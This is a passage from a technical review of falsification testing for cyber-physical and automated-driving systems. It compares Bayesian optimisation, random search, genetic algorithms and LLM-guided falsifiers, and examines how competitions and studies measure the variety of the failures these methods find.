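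Knowledge of physics can't explain all of the first-try successes. Without any names, the same small model still broke NNx, another requirement on the magnet controller, with its first simulation in every run, and it broke AT2 after 1.5 simulations on average. Its default guesses, perhaps at the limits or in the middle of the ranges, must happen to violate these requirements. The benchmarks are also public, so the models may have seen them in training. Names made the results worse on CC5, where the success rate fell from ten runs in ten to five and the average number of simulations rose from 12 to 59.

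With GPT-5 mini, LLM-Falsifier failed in every run on AT51, AT54, the steam condenser requirement and a version of NN that allows a larger position error. The limit of 100 simulations can't be the only reason, since FReaK averaged fewer than 50 on each. AT51 and AT54 concern gears, where robustness is often flat, and Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues suggest telling the model how engine speed determines the gear. Stronger language models may also help. On CCx, GPT-5 nano succeeded in one run and GPT-5 mini in all ten. But on AT54, only gpt-oss-20b found a violation, in one run of ten.

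GLLMPro had similar results in the fixed format. It falsified AT1 and AT2 on the first simulation in every run. On CC5, it failed in three runs and averaged 251 simulations in the others, while random search succeeded in every run and averaged 37.

A method that needs fewer simulations can still take longer. On the transmission, LLM-Falsifier took 82 seconds per step with GPT-5 mini, so its average of 4.7 steps on AT6b took over six minutes. Random search needed 251 simulations on AT6b and would have finished sooner if each one took less than about 1.5 seconds. When each simulation takes an hour, the language model's delay hardly matters.

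In the free format, LLM-Falsifier uses the same control points, interpolation and ranges as ConBO-LS, so Bayesian optimisation could have returned any input that LLM-Falsifier returns. The language model chooses better inputs from this shared set on many requirements, but it can't lengthen the drive or add a sixth car.

### No credit for variety

Both the competition and Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues count simulations only up to the first counterexample, so a tool that finds the same full-throttle drive in all ten runs scores as well as one that finds ten different failures. When a language model's first guess violates AT1 in all ten runs, those guesses may well be almost identical.

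These rules affect how teams design their tools. ConBO-LS drops a requirement after one violation, so it never looks for a second way to violate that requirement. GLLMPro rejects repeated tests, but it treats two tests as different if any value differs within 14 digits, so a test with a throttle of 99.999 counts as new after one with a throttle of 100. Kundu and colleagues argue that decision trees are good for finding several counterexamples, but their competition results don't show whether this is true.

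Teams already submit the violating input from every successful run, so the organisers could compare tools by measuring how much the inputs from each tool's ten runs differ. This would cover only the first failure in each run.

### A driving test with two kinds of failure

In *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025) at the Politecnico di Milano tested a motion planner that follows or overtakes a slower vehicle on a straight two-lane road. They counted two kinds of failure. Either the car leaves the road, or the planner finds no valid plan at the start.

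The researchers first varied three numbers: the speeds of the two vehicles and the gap between them. A full grid with 11 values for each took 1,331 simulations. A clustering program, which groups nearby results, found two groups of failures in the grid, with 52 and 56 members. Each group corresponded to one way of failing. Bayesian optimisation started with 15 simulations and continued until it found at least one member of each group, up to a limit of 150 simulations. They ran four versions, ten times each.

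With Thompson sampling, every run found both kinds of failure, and it took fewer than 100 simulations on average to find each. Probability of improvement did worse, missing one kind in five of ten runs when the score was the car's sideways movement and in two of ten when the score was whether the planner had found a plan. In Awasthi and colleagues' example run of the sideways-movement version, the search found a failure in which the car left the road and then kept testing nearby inputs.

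Awasthi and colleagues describe the method as one to two orders of magnitude more efficient than testing the full grid. But the full grid is a weak baseline, because it runs every combination even after it has found both groups of failures. They did not test random search. If each group fills about the same share of the ranges as it does of the grid, random search would need about 25 simulations on average to find a particular group and 37 to find both. It would have less than a 1% chance of missing at least one group in 150 simulations. Probability of improvement missed one in up to half its runs, so it was probably much worse than random search at finding both.

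The second test added the car's position in its lane, the wind and the road friction, which enlarged the grid to 19,800 simulations. The car left the road in 6,174 of them, and the planner had no plan in 720. Bayesian optimisation, using Thompson sampling with sideways movement as the score, quickly found cases where the car left the road. But in one run it took 472 simulations to find a case where the planner had no plan, whereas random search would take about 28 on average.

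This happens because the score makes a run where the planner has no plan look safe. The car never moves, so the simulator records its starting position, 1.75 metres sideways, and a run counts as leaving the road only above 3.5 metres. The surrogate then steers the search away from similar failures. Awasthi and colleagues made the search for the smaller group faster and more consistent by alternating between the two scores.

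An engineer could use two scores here because both kinds of failure were already known. The researchers also knew from the full grid when the search had found every group. For a system whose simulations take an hour each, a grid of 19,800 would take more than two years on one machine. Without it, a tester wouldn't know how many groups there are.

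## How the variety of a set of failures is measured

Without a full grid like the one Awasthi and colleagues ran, a tester has only a list of counterexamples and needs another way to judge how much they differ. Researchers compare the inputs or the system's behaviour, sort the failures into groups, or look for their causes. A set of failures can seem varied by one of these measures but not by another.

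### Distance between inputs

The simplest measure treats each test input, a list of numbers, as a point and calculates the distance between points. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025), on testing software agents that learn by trial and error, uses the mean distance from a new scenario to the ones already selected. Calculating this distance doesn't require a simulation, so a search can use it when choosing the next test.

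The main weakness of Euclidean distance between inputs is that it counts input values that have no effect on the failure. For example, suppose two full-throttle drives violate AT1 and differ only in their last two throttle values, which are 100 in one drive and 0 in the other. The drives are 141 units apart, although those values come too late to affect the violation.

The mean distance between pairs of failures can also be high when a set contains duplicates. Suppose a system has one input number and a search finds failures at 0, 0, 9 and 9. The mean distance is 6, which is higher than the 5 for failures at 0, 3, 6 and 9. Averaging each failure's distance to its nearest neighbour instead gives 0 for the first set and 3 for the second. But this measure is very sensitive to repeats, and even a varied set scores 0 if every failure in it appears twice.

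### Distance between trajectories

A tester can compare behaviour by measuring the distance between trajectories. Dynamic time warping, a common method, stretches or compresses two trajectories in time until they match as closely as possible, then adds up the remaining distances. Two drones that fly the same route at different speeds therefore count as nearly identical, which can hide an important difference in timing.

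A yearly drone-testing competition now scores the variety of both test inputs and flight paths. Entrants place obstacles near a simulated drone's route, and a test is critical if the drone comes within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. In 2024, the organisers reduced a tool's score according to the share of its tests with similar flight paths. In 2025, they ranked tools partly on how little the obstacles in different tests overlapped. Under the 2026 rules, the input score is the total area that the obstacles cover divided by the mean area of one obstacle, and is higher if the obstacles vary in size. The output score is the mean distance from each flight path to its nearest neighbour, measured by dynamic time warping.

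Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, ran their own tool under these rules. A neural network serves as the surrogate and predicts how close the drone will come to an obstacle. The tool discards tests that look safe and keeps those that add most to the input score. On one of the three missions, the results for 20 tests per tool were:

| Tool | Critical tests | Input diversity | Output diversity |
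|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinah and colleagues | 19 | 32.76 | 2.41 |
| Intelligent-UAV-Gen | 19 | 8.64 | 3.11 |
| TLQD | 10 | 4.74 | 39.62 |
| Surrealist | 0 | 3.00 | 4.26 |

The two tools with the lowest input diversity had the highest output diversity. The surrogate-based tool ranked first for input diversity in all three missions but third or fourth for output diversity. Shrinah and colleagues suspect that the test generator contributed more to this lower ranking than the surrogate did, because the generator placed small obstacles in a restricted area around one stretch of the route. They did not run the comparison with a purely random generator that they say would be needed to confirm this.

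The output diversity score covers all 20 flights, safe or not, so it measures the variety of a tool's tests rather than the variety of the failures among them. Surrealist came second on this score even though none of its tests was critical.

### Clusters, coverage and entropy

Another approach is to sort the failures into clusters and count how many clusters a method reached. Extra copies of one failure don't raise this count. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, pooled the failures from all the methods they compared and clustered inputs and trajectories separately. A method's coverage is the share of these clusters in which it found at least one failure. (Researchers who sample failures by likelihood use "density" and "coverage" for measures that compare the sample with a reference distribution.) Because the clusters come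 from the pooled results, a method can have 100% coverage even if every method missed some failure mode.

Coverage treats a cluster with one failure the same as a cluster with a hundred. Entropy measures how evenly the failures are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of a method's failures in cluster i. Suppose a search finds ten failures, nine in one cluster and one in another. The entropy is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.47 bits. If they split five and five, it is 1 bit, although both sets contain two clusters.

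A set of failures with lower entropy can be just as useful. If the search with the even split continues and finds another 90 failures in the first cluster, the split becomes 95 to 5 and the entropy drops to 0.29 bits. The engineer still has the original ten failures and has lost only the time spent finding the other 90.

### How the SBFT competition scored variety

The workshop on Search-Based and Fuzz Testing (SBFT) made variety the basis of its ranking for cyber-physical systems in 2023. Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues (2023), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2023*, describe how six tools generated roads on which a simulated car would leave its lane. The organisers described each failure by four features:

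- how many directions the road covers
- its sharpest curvature
- how much the steering angle varied
- the car's average position in the lane

They divided the range of each feature into ten intervals, which makes a map of 10,000 cells. To exclude parts of the road that had nothing to do with the failure, they used only the 30 metres before and after it. A tool's score for a run was the number of cells it reached, divided by the number that all tools reached in all their runs on the same driving agent. They averaged this score over runs and added the results for two agents.

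The organisers reported the number of failures separately. CRAG found the most on both agents, averaging 43.3 and 6.0 per run, and also had the highest variety score, 0.222. RIGAA was second in both number and variety, with a variety score of 0.151. Biagiola and colleagues take the similar pattern in failure counts and coverage as a sign that the failures were quite diverse. But the two would partly match anyway, because a tool can't reach more cells than it has failures. Because the intervals are fixed, two nearly identical failures can also fall on either side of a boundary and count as different.

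In *SBFT Tool Competition 2024*, Biagiola and Klikovits (2024) calculated a diversity score with half the weight on the feature map and a quarter each on cluster coverage and entropy. They scaled entropy by its maximum over all clusters. On one of the two agents, OptAngle found more failures than AmbieGenVAE (167 per run against 49), but they were less varied (a diversity score of 0.20 against 0.30).

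Later car competitions set different tasks. At a related conference in 2025, entrants had to select likely failures from existing tests. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) measured diversity by the average curvature of the selected roads and found no clear difference between tools. As described, that average is a poor measure of variety because it would be the same for ten copies of a road as for one. In the 2026 SBFT edition, tools had to order existing tests so that failures came early. *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) lists no diversity measure for this task.

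### SimFusion: high coverage or high entropy

A comparison in *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much the choice between coverage and entropy can matter. The study covered two automated driving systems in three scenarios. In the first two, Autoware Mini has to brake for a pedestrian or react to a car cutting in. These scenarios used CARLA, a high-fidelity simulator that models sensors and vehicle physics in detail, and a simple low-fidelity motion simulator that gives the system the true positions of obstacles. In the third, FrenetiX changes lanes on a motorway, with BeamNG.tech as the high-fidelity simulator and CommonRoad as the low-fidelity one.

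SimFusion first runs a set of driving scenarios in both a fast simulator and a detailed one, then trains a classifier to predict whether the two will agree on pass or fail. A genetic algorithm then generates new scenarios. SimFusion runs each new scenario in the fast simulator if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and in the detailed one otherwise.

Sorokin and colleagues compared this with using only one of the simulators and with a surrogate-based method. The surrogate predicts scores such as the smallest distance to the pedestrian. If the range of likely values lies entirely on one side of the pass/fail boundary, the method skips the simulation. All four methods used the same genetic algorithm, and the researchers ran each one six times per scenario.

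SimFusion found an average of 156 failures per run, counting only those confirmed in the high-fidelity simulator. The surrogate method found 96, high-fidelity simulation alone 74 and low-fidelity simulation alone 8. SimFusion used 31% fewer high-fidelity simulations than the high-fidelity-only search, but it missed some failures. In the braking scenario, 20% of a sample of tests that had passed in the fast simulator failed when rerun in CARLA.

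To measure variety, the study described each failure by features such as speed, braking and smallest distance, then clustered the failures from all four methods together. The table gives coverage followed by entropy, both in per cent as published. The averages are calculated from the three scenarios.

| Method | Emergency braking | Cut-in | Lane change | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low fidelity only | 23 / 64 | 0 / 0 | 22 / 31 | 15 / 32 |
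| High fidelity only | 60 / 80 | 83 / 32 | 77 / 48 | 73 / 53 |
| Surrogate | 11 / 91 | 17 / 7 | 55 / 54 | 28 / 51 |
| SimFusion | 94 / 43 | 100 / 34 | 88 / 58 | 94 / 45 |

SimFusion has the highest average coverage, at 94%, but its average entropy of 0.45 ranks third, behind high-fidelity simulation alone and the surrogate. Sorokin and colleagues cite both figures in concluding that SimFusion has the highest diversity overall.

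In emergency braking, the surrogate method had the highest entropy of any method, 91% against SimFusion's 43%. Its failures were spread more evenly than those of a search that simulated every test, which is evidence against the claim that surrogates always narrow a search. But it reached only 11% of the clusters, so the 91% can't be a percentage of the maximum entropy over all clusters, as in the SBFT scoring. With 18 clusters, for example, a method that reached two of them could score at most 24% on that scale. The published figure may instead mean 0.91 bits, which a split of about 2 to 1 between two clusters would produce.

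The failures found with the surrogate had higher entropy than those found with high-fidelity simulation alone in two of the three scenarios, but lower coverage in all three. Coverage matters more to an engineer who wants to know every way the car can fail, because discarding duplicates is easier than finding a missing failure mode. The result is only indirect evidence about Bayesian optimisation, because a genetic algorithm generated the tests, and the surrogate was trained before the search and used to skip simulations.

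### Where one cluster ends

Coverage and entropy both depend on how finely the tester divides the failures. Suppose tool A finds four collisions, at impact speeds of 10, 12, 14 and 16 km/h, and tool B finds four at 10, 10.5, 40 and 40.5 km/h. If the tester links collisions less than 1 km/h apart, A has four clusters and B has two. If the limit is 3 km/h, A has one cluster and B still has two, so B now ranks as more varied than A.

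There is no standard way to set this limit. Biagiola and Tonella chose the number of clusters with the silhouette score, which is high when clusters are compact and far apart. They accepted a larger number only if it raised the score by at least 20%, which favours a few broad clusters. *Dynasto* (2026) calibrated the distance at which two failures count as duplicates on about 100 hand-picked scenarios. SimFusion's clustering required at least three failures per cluster for Autoware Mini and six for FrenetiX. A failure mode that all the methods together found only once or twice therefore couldn't count, although rare failures are often what testers want to find in a mature system.

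One safeguard is to repeat the comparison with several clustering settings. In *DreamTest*, which presents a surrogate that predicts how a whole run will unfold, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the number of clusters from 2 to 40, and their method covered the most clusters at almost every setting. In *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* (2026), which compares seven methods of generating tests, raising the similarity threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 increased one method's count from 5,910 clusters to 6,590, but the order of the seven methods stayed the same. These two rankings were fairly robust to these settings, whereas SimFusion's ranking changed with the measure used.

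### Same symptom or same cause

Clustering groups failures that look alike, but an engineer usually wants to know which ones have the same cause. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, November 2026) had to make this distinction for a different purpose. Its method starts with one known failure of the Autoware driving software and generates new scenarios that should fail for the same reason, so that engineers can check a repair under varied conditions.

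An automatic check labels each failure by its symptom: a collision, a red-light violation, a lane invasion or a stuck car. Two collisions can have different causes, so Bug2Scenario also writes a root-cause pattern for the original failure. The pattern records which road users and objects were involved, how they interacted, what symptom followed and which conditions a new scenario must keep. For example, another vehicle partly blocks the car's route, and the car enters the area of conflict without slowing down before the impact. This pattern would change if the other vehicle were moved off the route, but not if the sky were a different colour.

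A language model proposes the explanation and the new scenarios, and fixed rules turn these into files the simulator can run. Reviewers then compare the video and recorded data with the pattern. They label the cause as strictly preserved, partly preserved or near the boundary, or not preserved. The strict label requires clear evidence of the same mechanism, so a matching symptom isn't enough.

In one example, the original failure was a collision with a vehicle on the car's route. A language model that received only the symptom label and a summary of the scenario produced a scenario in which the car ran a red light instead. When the model received the root-cause pattern, it produced a scenario that kept the original collision mechanism.

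Cao and colleagues reviewed 180 scenarios from Bug2Scenario. The automatic check found a failure in 94 of them, but the reviewers confirmed the original cause in only 65 of the 180. They labelled 34 as partial or boundary cases and 81 as not preserved. The language model without the pattern achieved 53 strict matches out of 180, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Including partial and boundary cases raised the totals to 99 for Bug2Scenario and 80 for the language model, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.011). The result of such a comparison can therefore depend on how strictly "the same cause" is defined, even when people judge the cause.

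This kind of review takes far more work than clustering, and it compares each new failure with one original rather than sorting a whole set. The pattern also describes what happened on the road, not which part of the software was at fault. Two collisions with the same pattern could need different repairs if the car failed to detect the other vehicle in one, but detected it and braked too late in the other.

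## Why the search returns similar failures

A search can return near-identical failures because it stops at the first one, looks for the largest violation, or has an acquisition function that keeps returning to the same place. Its score may also fail to distinguish between different failures, or the inputs it can try may produce only one kind. Only the acquisition function, with the surrogate model it relies on, is specific to Bayesian optimisation. Random search can also stop too early or have too narrow a range of inputs, and a genetic algorithm can have both of these problems as well as a poor goal or score. The system may also have only one way to fail, as is probably the case with AT1, and then no search can find different failures.

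### Stopping at the first violation

Suppose a random test has a 9% chance of causing failure type A and a 1% chance of causing type B. A random search that stops at its first failure reports A in 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 90% of runs. If an engineer repeats the search ten times, the chance that every run reports A is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Getting this below 5% takes 29 runs.

The runs miss B partly because they stop early, but also because B is rare. Each run takes ten simulations on average, so ten runs take about 100. A single random search of 100 simulations that continued after each failure would miss B with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, almost the same as for the ten separate runs. Stopping early does harm when the tester accepts the first run's result and doesn't search again.

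Ten short runs of Bayesian optimisation differ from one long run because each short run starts from new random inputs and so has another chance of finding B first. A long run keeps its surrogate, so the data from the first failure influence every later choice of input.

*Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) measures success and variety separately, using samples with a fixed number of tests. The falsification rate is the share of samples that contain a failing test. The falsification diversity is the diversity of the failing tests within a sample, averaged over the samples. In the example, samples of 100 random tests have a falsification rate of almost 100%, but more than a third of the samples contain no B.

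### Looking for the deepest violation

Now suppose that every A failure has lower robustness than every B failure, and that each run does 20 random tests and reports the one with the lowest robustness. A run reports B only if at least one test hits B and none hits A, which has a probability of 0.91²⁰ − 0.90²⁰, or about 3%. The probability that none of ten such runs reports B is 0.74, compared with 0.35 for ten runs that each stop at the first failure.

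More testing makes a run less likely to report B. With 100 tests per run, the chance falls to about 1 in 19,000, although 63% of runs hit B at least once. The tester could recover B from those runs by saving every failing test. A real optimiser makes the problem worse, because it also uses its later simulations to look for even lower values near A.

If B were the deeper type, minimising would help, because the program would report B in 63% of runs with 100 tests. An engineer who cares most about severe failures therefore has good reason to minimise, provided that lower robustness means a more serious failure. That may not hold when the requirement combines different units.

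### Going back to the best point

If Bayesian optimisation continues after finding a failure, the acquisition function determines whether it searches elsewhere. Suppose the lowest robustness so far is −2, at an A failure. The table compares an untried input near that failure with one in a little-explored area that happens to contain B.

| | Near A, soon after the first failure | Near A, after many tests there | Little-explored area |
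|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted robustness | −1.9 | −1.9 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Expected improvement on −2 | 0.04 | 0.000000001 | 0.00000003 |
| Mean minus two deviations | −2.3 | −1.94 | −0.5 |
| Chance of a violation | almost 100% | almost 100% | 16% |

At first, all three rules pick the input near A. After many tests there, expected improvement switches to the little-explored area, because the program now estimates almost no chance of a result below −2 near A. The chance of a violation near A never drops, so a program that always picks the most likely violation would keep testing inputs near A. The lower confidence bound would do the same unless its exploration setting β is above 5.

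The active-learning method of 2017 reduces this problem by choosing candidates at random, with probability proportional to their estimated chance of violation. If 9% of the candidates lie near A and are certain to fail, and the rest each have a 16% chance, it tests near A 38% of the time. Once the surrogate's estimate for the rest falls to 1%, that share rises to 91%.

Defenders of Bayesian optimisation usually argue that its uncertainty term pushes the search into regions it has not yet sampled, and there is some evidence for this. In *LAMBDA*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared several searches on a mathematical function with two inputs and four equally high peaks, which stand in for four equally severe kinds of failure. After 1,500 evaluations, a genetic algorithm had found two of the peaks, while plain Bayesian optimisation had sampled towards all four, as well as some lower peaks.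 The four peaks lie near the corners, so Bayesian optimisation's preference for the edges of the input space may have helped.

TuRBO found only two peaks even though it searched four boxes at once. On a harder function with five inputs and five peaks, its results varied greatly from run to run. Wu and colleagues scored coverage with F2, which runs from 0 to 1 and mainly reflects how much of the critical space the samples reveal. TuRBO averaged 0.89 and found every peak in its best run, but scored 0.45 in its worst, when most of its boxes settled on the same two peaks. Random search found no peaks in 50,000 evaluations.

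Searches that exploit their earlier results can reveal more than random sampling when failures are rare. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) used test results to map which inputs put a driving system in danger. With four inputs, samples from an optimising search gave a better map than random samples, which gave an F2 score of only 0.029 because hardly any of them landed in a dangerous region.

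When failures are common, the choice of search matters less. Wu and colleagues also tested a driving system that had to brake or swerve to avoid a stopping car ahead while another car approached in the next lane. The dangerous regions filled a large part of the input space, and random search reached an F2 score above 0.9 within 5,000 simulations.

A search can also return a cluster of similar failures without having got stuck. *Specification-Guided Critical Scenario Identification for Automated Driving* (Molin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2023) tested an emergency braking system behind a car that brakes abruptly, varying the speed of the car under test and the distance at which it starts to brake. The search used a surrogate and explicitly rewarded testing far from earlier inputs. It found 11 violations in 70 simulations, while an evenly spread sample of the same size found two.

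The search concentrated on high speeds and short braking distances, as Molin and colleagues had expected. A car that goes faster and brakes later is more likely to get too close, so these failures are probably alike because of how the system works. The search varied only two numbers, so there may not have been a second kind of failure to find.

### A score that cannot tell failures apart

A genetic algorithm provides the best evidence that a search narrows when its score doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. In *From Conflicts to Collisions*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the Baidu Apollo driving software on a straight road with two other vehicles. The existing tools AV-Fuzzer and MOSAT favour scenarios that come close to a collision. Their new method first looks for conflicts, in which two vehicles would reach the same spot within three seconds of each other, and then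 tries to turn them into collisions. The table shows averages over three runs of 1,600 search steps.

| | AV-Fuzzer | MOSAT | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 302 | 266 | 310 |
| Types of collision | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| Steps to the first collision | 13 | 7 | 12 |

AV-Fuzzer found about as many collisions as the two-stage method but fewer than half as many types. It found its last new type after about 700 steps on average, so the remaining 900 or so produced only types it had already found. Chen, Zhang and colleagues blame the repeats on its distance score. The algorithm builds new scenarios from those that came closest to a collision, and these tend to share one pattern. AV-Fuzzer restarts when its scenarios become too similar, but this didn't prevent the repeats.

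The score can't be the whole explanation, because MOSAT also rewards closeness to a collision, yet it found nine types of failure. It changes several parts of a scenario at once, which moves the search further from the original scenario. The two-stage method also succeeds partly because of how it changes scenarios. It found seven types without its search for conflicts, and four when random changes also replaced its targeted ones.

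The search did not use a Gaussian process, so this cause is not specific to Bayesian optimisation. A surrogate fitted to the same distances would have the same limitation, because the score is its only information about a collision.

### What one logical scenario contains

The encoding limits the variety of failures before the search starts. According to *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026), testers generally choose the encoding themselves, without drawing directly on crash records.

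Within those limits, Bayesian optimisation can find several kinds of event. In *Exploration and Cluster-Based Analysis of Simulated Logical Scenarios*, a 2024 thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Schütt analysed the crossroads scenario in which a car turns right while a pedestrian crosses. Replays showed four outcomes: the car hit the pedestrian, the pedestrian walked into the waiting car, the car crossed first, or the pedestrian crossed first. The second outcome occurred because the simulated pedestrian followed a fixed path and ignored the car, so it may reveal more about the simulation than about the driving software.

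Many of the runs were near-duplicates. For example, a car that starts far away and meets a pedestrian who waits can produce the same encounter as a car that starts nearby and meets a pedestrian who doesn't wait. Schütt writes that the optimiser sampled densely around critical areas but with "no relation to what was happening". Clustering the runs by the car's trajectory gave two groups, which differed mainly in who crossed first. Schütt then reduced the runs to 18 representative scenarios, nine from each group.

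The choice of score affected which dangers showed up. Most scores compared only the car and the pedestrian. One that covered all the surrounding traffic gave a different map, in which the truck had more influence than the pedestrian. A search guided only by distance to the pedestrian could therefore fail to find a near miss with the truck.

Schütt also studied a T-junction where the car under test turns right across the path of another car. Three searches, each using a different score and 105 simulations, found the same dangerous region as a full grid of about 3,375 simulations. In some crashes there, the car under test drove into the other car, and in others it was hit from behind. The clustering put both kinds of collision in one group, probably because every simulation ended at the crash, which cut the trajectories short.

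The surrogates were less reliable as evidence that there was nothing else to find. Their 95% intervals should have contained about 95% of the grid results, but contained only 37% to 56%, depending on the score. In the areas that looked safe, they contained only 9% to 27%. Some rows in the published table add up to more than 100%, so the exact values are doubtful, but the shortfall is large.

Schütt attributes the poor predictions to the small number of simulations, especially in the areas that looked safe. The Gaussian process is also based on the assumption that scores change smoothly, but one of them rose sharply at the edge of the dangerous region. A small, isolated region of type B failures could therefore lie where the Gaussian process predicts safety. Random search doesn't have this problem because it makes no predictions.

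Adding more numbers to the encoding to get more varied failures makes the search harder. *Taming Uncertainty in Critical Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (ICST 2025) studied the opposite approach on a highway scenario. Its method measures how much each parameter affects the danger, so testers can choose which ones to vary. The researchers tried it with three search methods that differ in how strongly they exploit earlier results. Reducing parameter uncertainty helped some of the methods find critical scenarios, and the input values remained diverse.

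A simpler encoding therefore doesn't necessarily make the inputs more alike. However, varied inputs can still lead to similar failures. The improvement in finding critical scenarios depended on the search method.

### Exploitation does not always narrow the results

A search that exploits past results, such as a genetic algorithm, can find more varied failures than random testing. In *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021), a genetic algorithm caused twice as many failures in Baidu Apollo as random testing did, and the average Euclidean distance between the inputs that caused them was also larger. *Dynasto* compared the two methods for choosing the starting conditions of driving tests. The genetic algorithm found about 10% more clusters of failures, but the difference was not statistically significant.

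Finding more failures can make up for some repetition. A search that finds 190 failures of type A and 10 of type B has found as many of type B as a search that finds 10 of each, and more than enough to show that both types exist. Neither comparison tested Bayesian optimisation, but they show that a search can exploit its results and still find failures at least as varied as those found by random tests.

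### The case for a single counterexample

Many engineers don't need variety from a single search, because they can repair the failure and search again. In the example with types A and B, engineers who search at random until the first failure, repair it completely and search again need about 101 simulations on average to find both types. They would need the same number if they continued the first search until it had found both. The repair also gives direct evidence about causes, since B may disappear along with A if the two share a fault.

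This depends on the repair being complete. If it fixes only a tenth of the A cases, the next search will still report A 89% of the time. Repairs can also cause new faults. Practitioners interviewed for *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (2023) warned of this when a search concentrates on the parts of a driving system that come after perception. With Bayesian optimisation, the surrogate may also need new data after a repair, because the old simulations were run on the unrepaired system.

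Repairing one failure at a time works best when repairs are quick. If each repair takes weeks, a varied set of failures lets engineers work on several faults at once and start with the most serious. A single counterexample is less useful to an outside assessor who can't change the system, because it shows that the system is unsafe but not how many ways it can fail.

Another argument for stopping early is that finding different types of failure takes more simulations. In the example, finding one failure takes ten simulations on average and finding both types takes 101. Finding extra failures of any type can take far fewer. Kundu and colleagues found that FlexiFal needed nearly the same number of simulations for multiple counterexamples as for one, probably because building its surrogate used most of them. But many failures may be of only a few kinds, and *Dynasto*'s roughly 200 unique failures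 per driving system fell into about 12 patterns.

How much extra searching it takes to find varied failures also depends on the search method. The two-stage method of Chen, Zhang and colleagues found more than twice as many types of collision as AV-Fuzzer in the same number of steps, and it found its first collision just as quickly.

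## Bayesian methods that look for many failures or for the failure boundary

Engineers who want more than one failure can use the same surrogate, a Gaussian process fitted to past simulations, to help estimate how much of the input space leads to failure, or to pick tests that will probably fail but lie far from the failures already found. Both goals usually take more simulations than finding one counterexample, and the second needs a measure of distance between scenarios.

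### Mapping the boundary with Part-X

Part-X looks for the boundary where robustness is zero, which separates the inputs that meet the requirement from those that violate it. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, assume that an engineer wants to know about every violation, however slight. The method works as follows:

1. Treat the whole input space as one undecided box.
2. In each undecided box, simulate a spread of inputs and fit a separate Gaussian process to the results. Then simulate a few more inputs with high expected improvement, which favours low robustness.
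3. Use the surrogate to estimate the lowest and highest plausible robustness anywhere in the box.
4. If even the highest value is below zero, label the box violating. If even the lowest is above zero, label it satisfying.
5. Cut each box that is still undecided in half along a randomly chosen input, and go back to step 2. Stop when the simulations run out, or when every box has a label or is too small to cut.

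For example, Part-X labels a box as violating if its plausible robustness runs from −6 to −1, and as satisfying if it runs from 2 to 9. If the range is −1 to 4, Part-X splits the box.

Part-X also keeps testing the boxes it has labelled, running more simulations in those where the surrogate predicts a higher chance of violation. If new results contradict a label, Part-X withdraws it. This makes it less likely to miss a small group of failures in an area that first looked safe.

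Separate surrogates also handle jumps in robustness better, because a jump in one box doesn't distort the predictions in another. Part-X can find several unconnected failing regions without a rule for how far apart two failures must be. But these regions may not match failure modes one-to-one, because two separate boxes may contain the same kind of crash, and one box may contain two kinds.

The method can handle only a few inputs because the number of boxes becomes too large. Halving the range of each of ten inputs once gives 1,024 boxes. In the 2025 competition, each undecided box needed at least 20 simulations for its surrogate, so 1,024 undecided boxes would need over 20,000 simulations, but the budget was 2,000. Pedrielli and colleagues list higher dimensions as future work.

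### Estimating the share of inputs that fail

Part-X uses its surrogates to estimate the share of the input space that violates the requirement. That share equals the probability of failure only if all inputs are equally likely.

Pedrielli and colleagues tested Part-X on the F-16 benchmark with three inputs and 5,000 simulations per run. When the aircraft started at 2,300 feet, Part-X estimated that about 5.3% of inputs led to a crash, with 95% bounds of 5.2% and 5.4% (percentages calculated from the published volumes). Random sampling also estimated about 5.3%, but its bounds were about eight times as far apart. When the aircraft started at 2,338 feet, Part-X estimated that only about 0.04% of inputs led to a crash. It found a crash in 35 of 50 runs, compared with 15 for random sampling.

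Neither method found a crash at 2,338.5 feet. Part-X estimated that between zero and about 0.07% of the inputs cause one. An engineer can use this estimate to decide whether to accept the risk or to run more simulations where a crash seems most likely.

The competition results are less convincing. AT2 requires the transmission's engine speed to stay below 4,750 revolutions per minute for ten seconds. For free input signals in the 2025 competition, Khandait and colleagues report that Part-X's 95% bounds on the share of inputs that violate AT2 were 9.45% and 18.0%. Random search needed 7.6 simulations on average to find a violation, which suggests a share of about 13% if it used the same signals.

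The bounds for AT2 are therefore plausible, but random sampling would have given tighter ones. If the true share is 13%, 2,000 random simulations would give bounds of about 11.5% and 14.5%. When failures are this common, Part-X is useful mainly because it also shows where they are.

In the fixed format, where both methods used the same kind of signals, several of the bounds look wrong:

| Requirement | Failing share implied by random search | Part-X 95% bounds |
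|---|---|---|
| AT2 | 5.3% | 11.6% to 27.7% |
| AT51 | 4.9% | 22.2% to 58.6% |
| AT54 | 2.1% | 0% to 7.7% |
| AT6a | 0.6% | 5.8% to 19.4% |
| CC5 | 2.7% | 20.9% to 59.0% |
| CCx | 0.07% | 0% to 0% |

Each random-search figure comes from ten violations or fewer, so it could be wrong by a factor of about two. An error of that size can't explain the result for AT6a, where Part-X's lower bound is nine times the random-search figure. For CCx, both bounds are zero even though Part-X found a violation in all ten runs.

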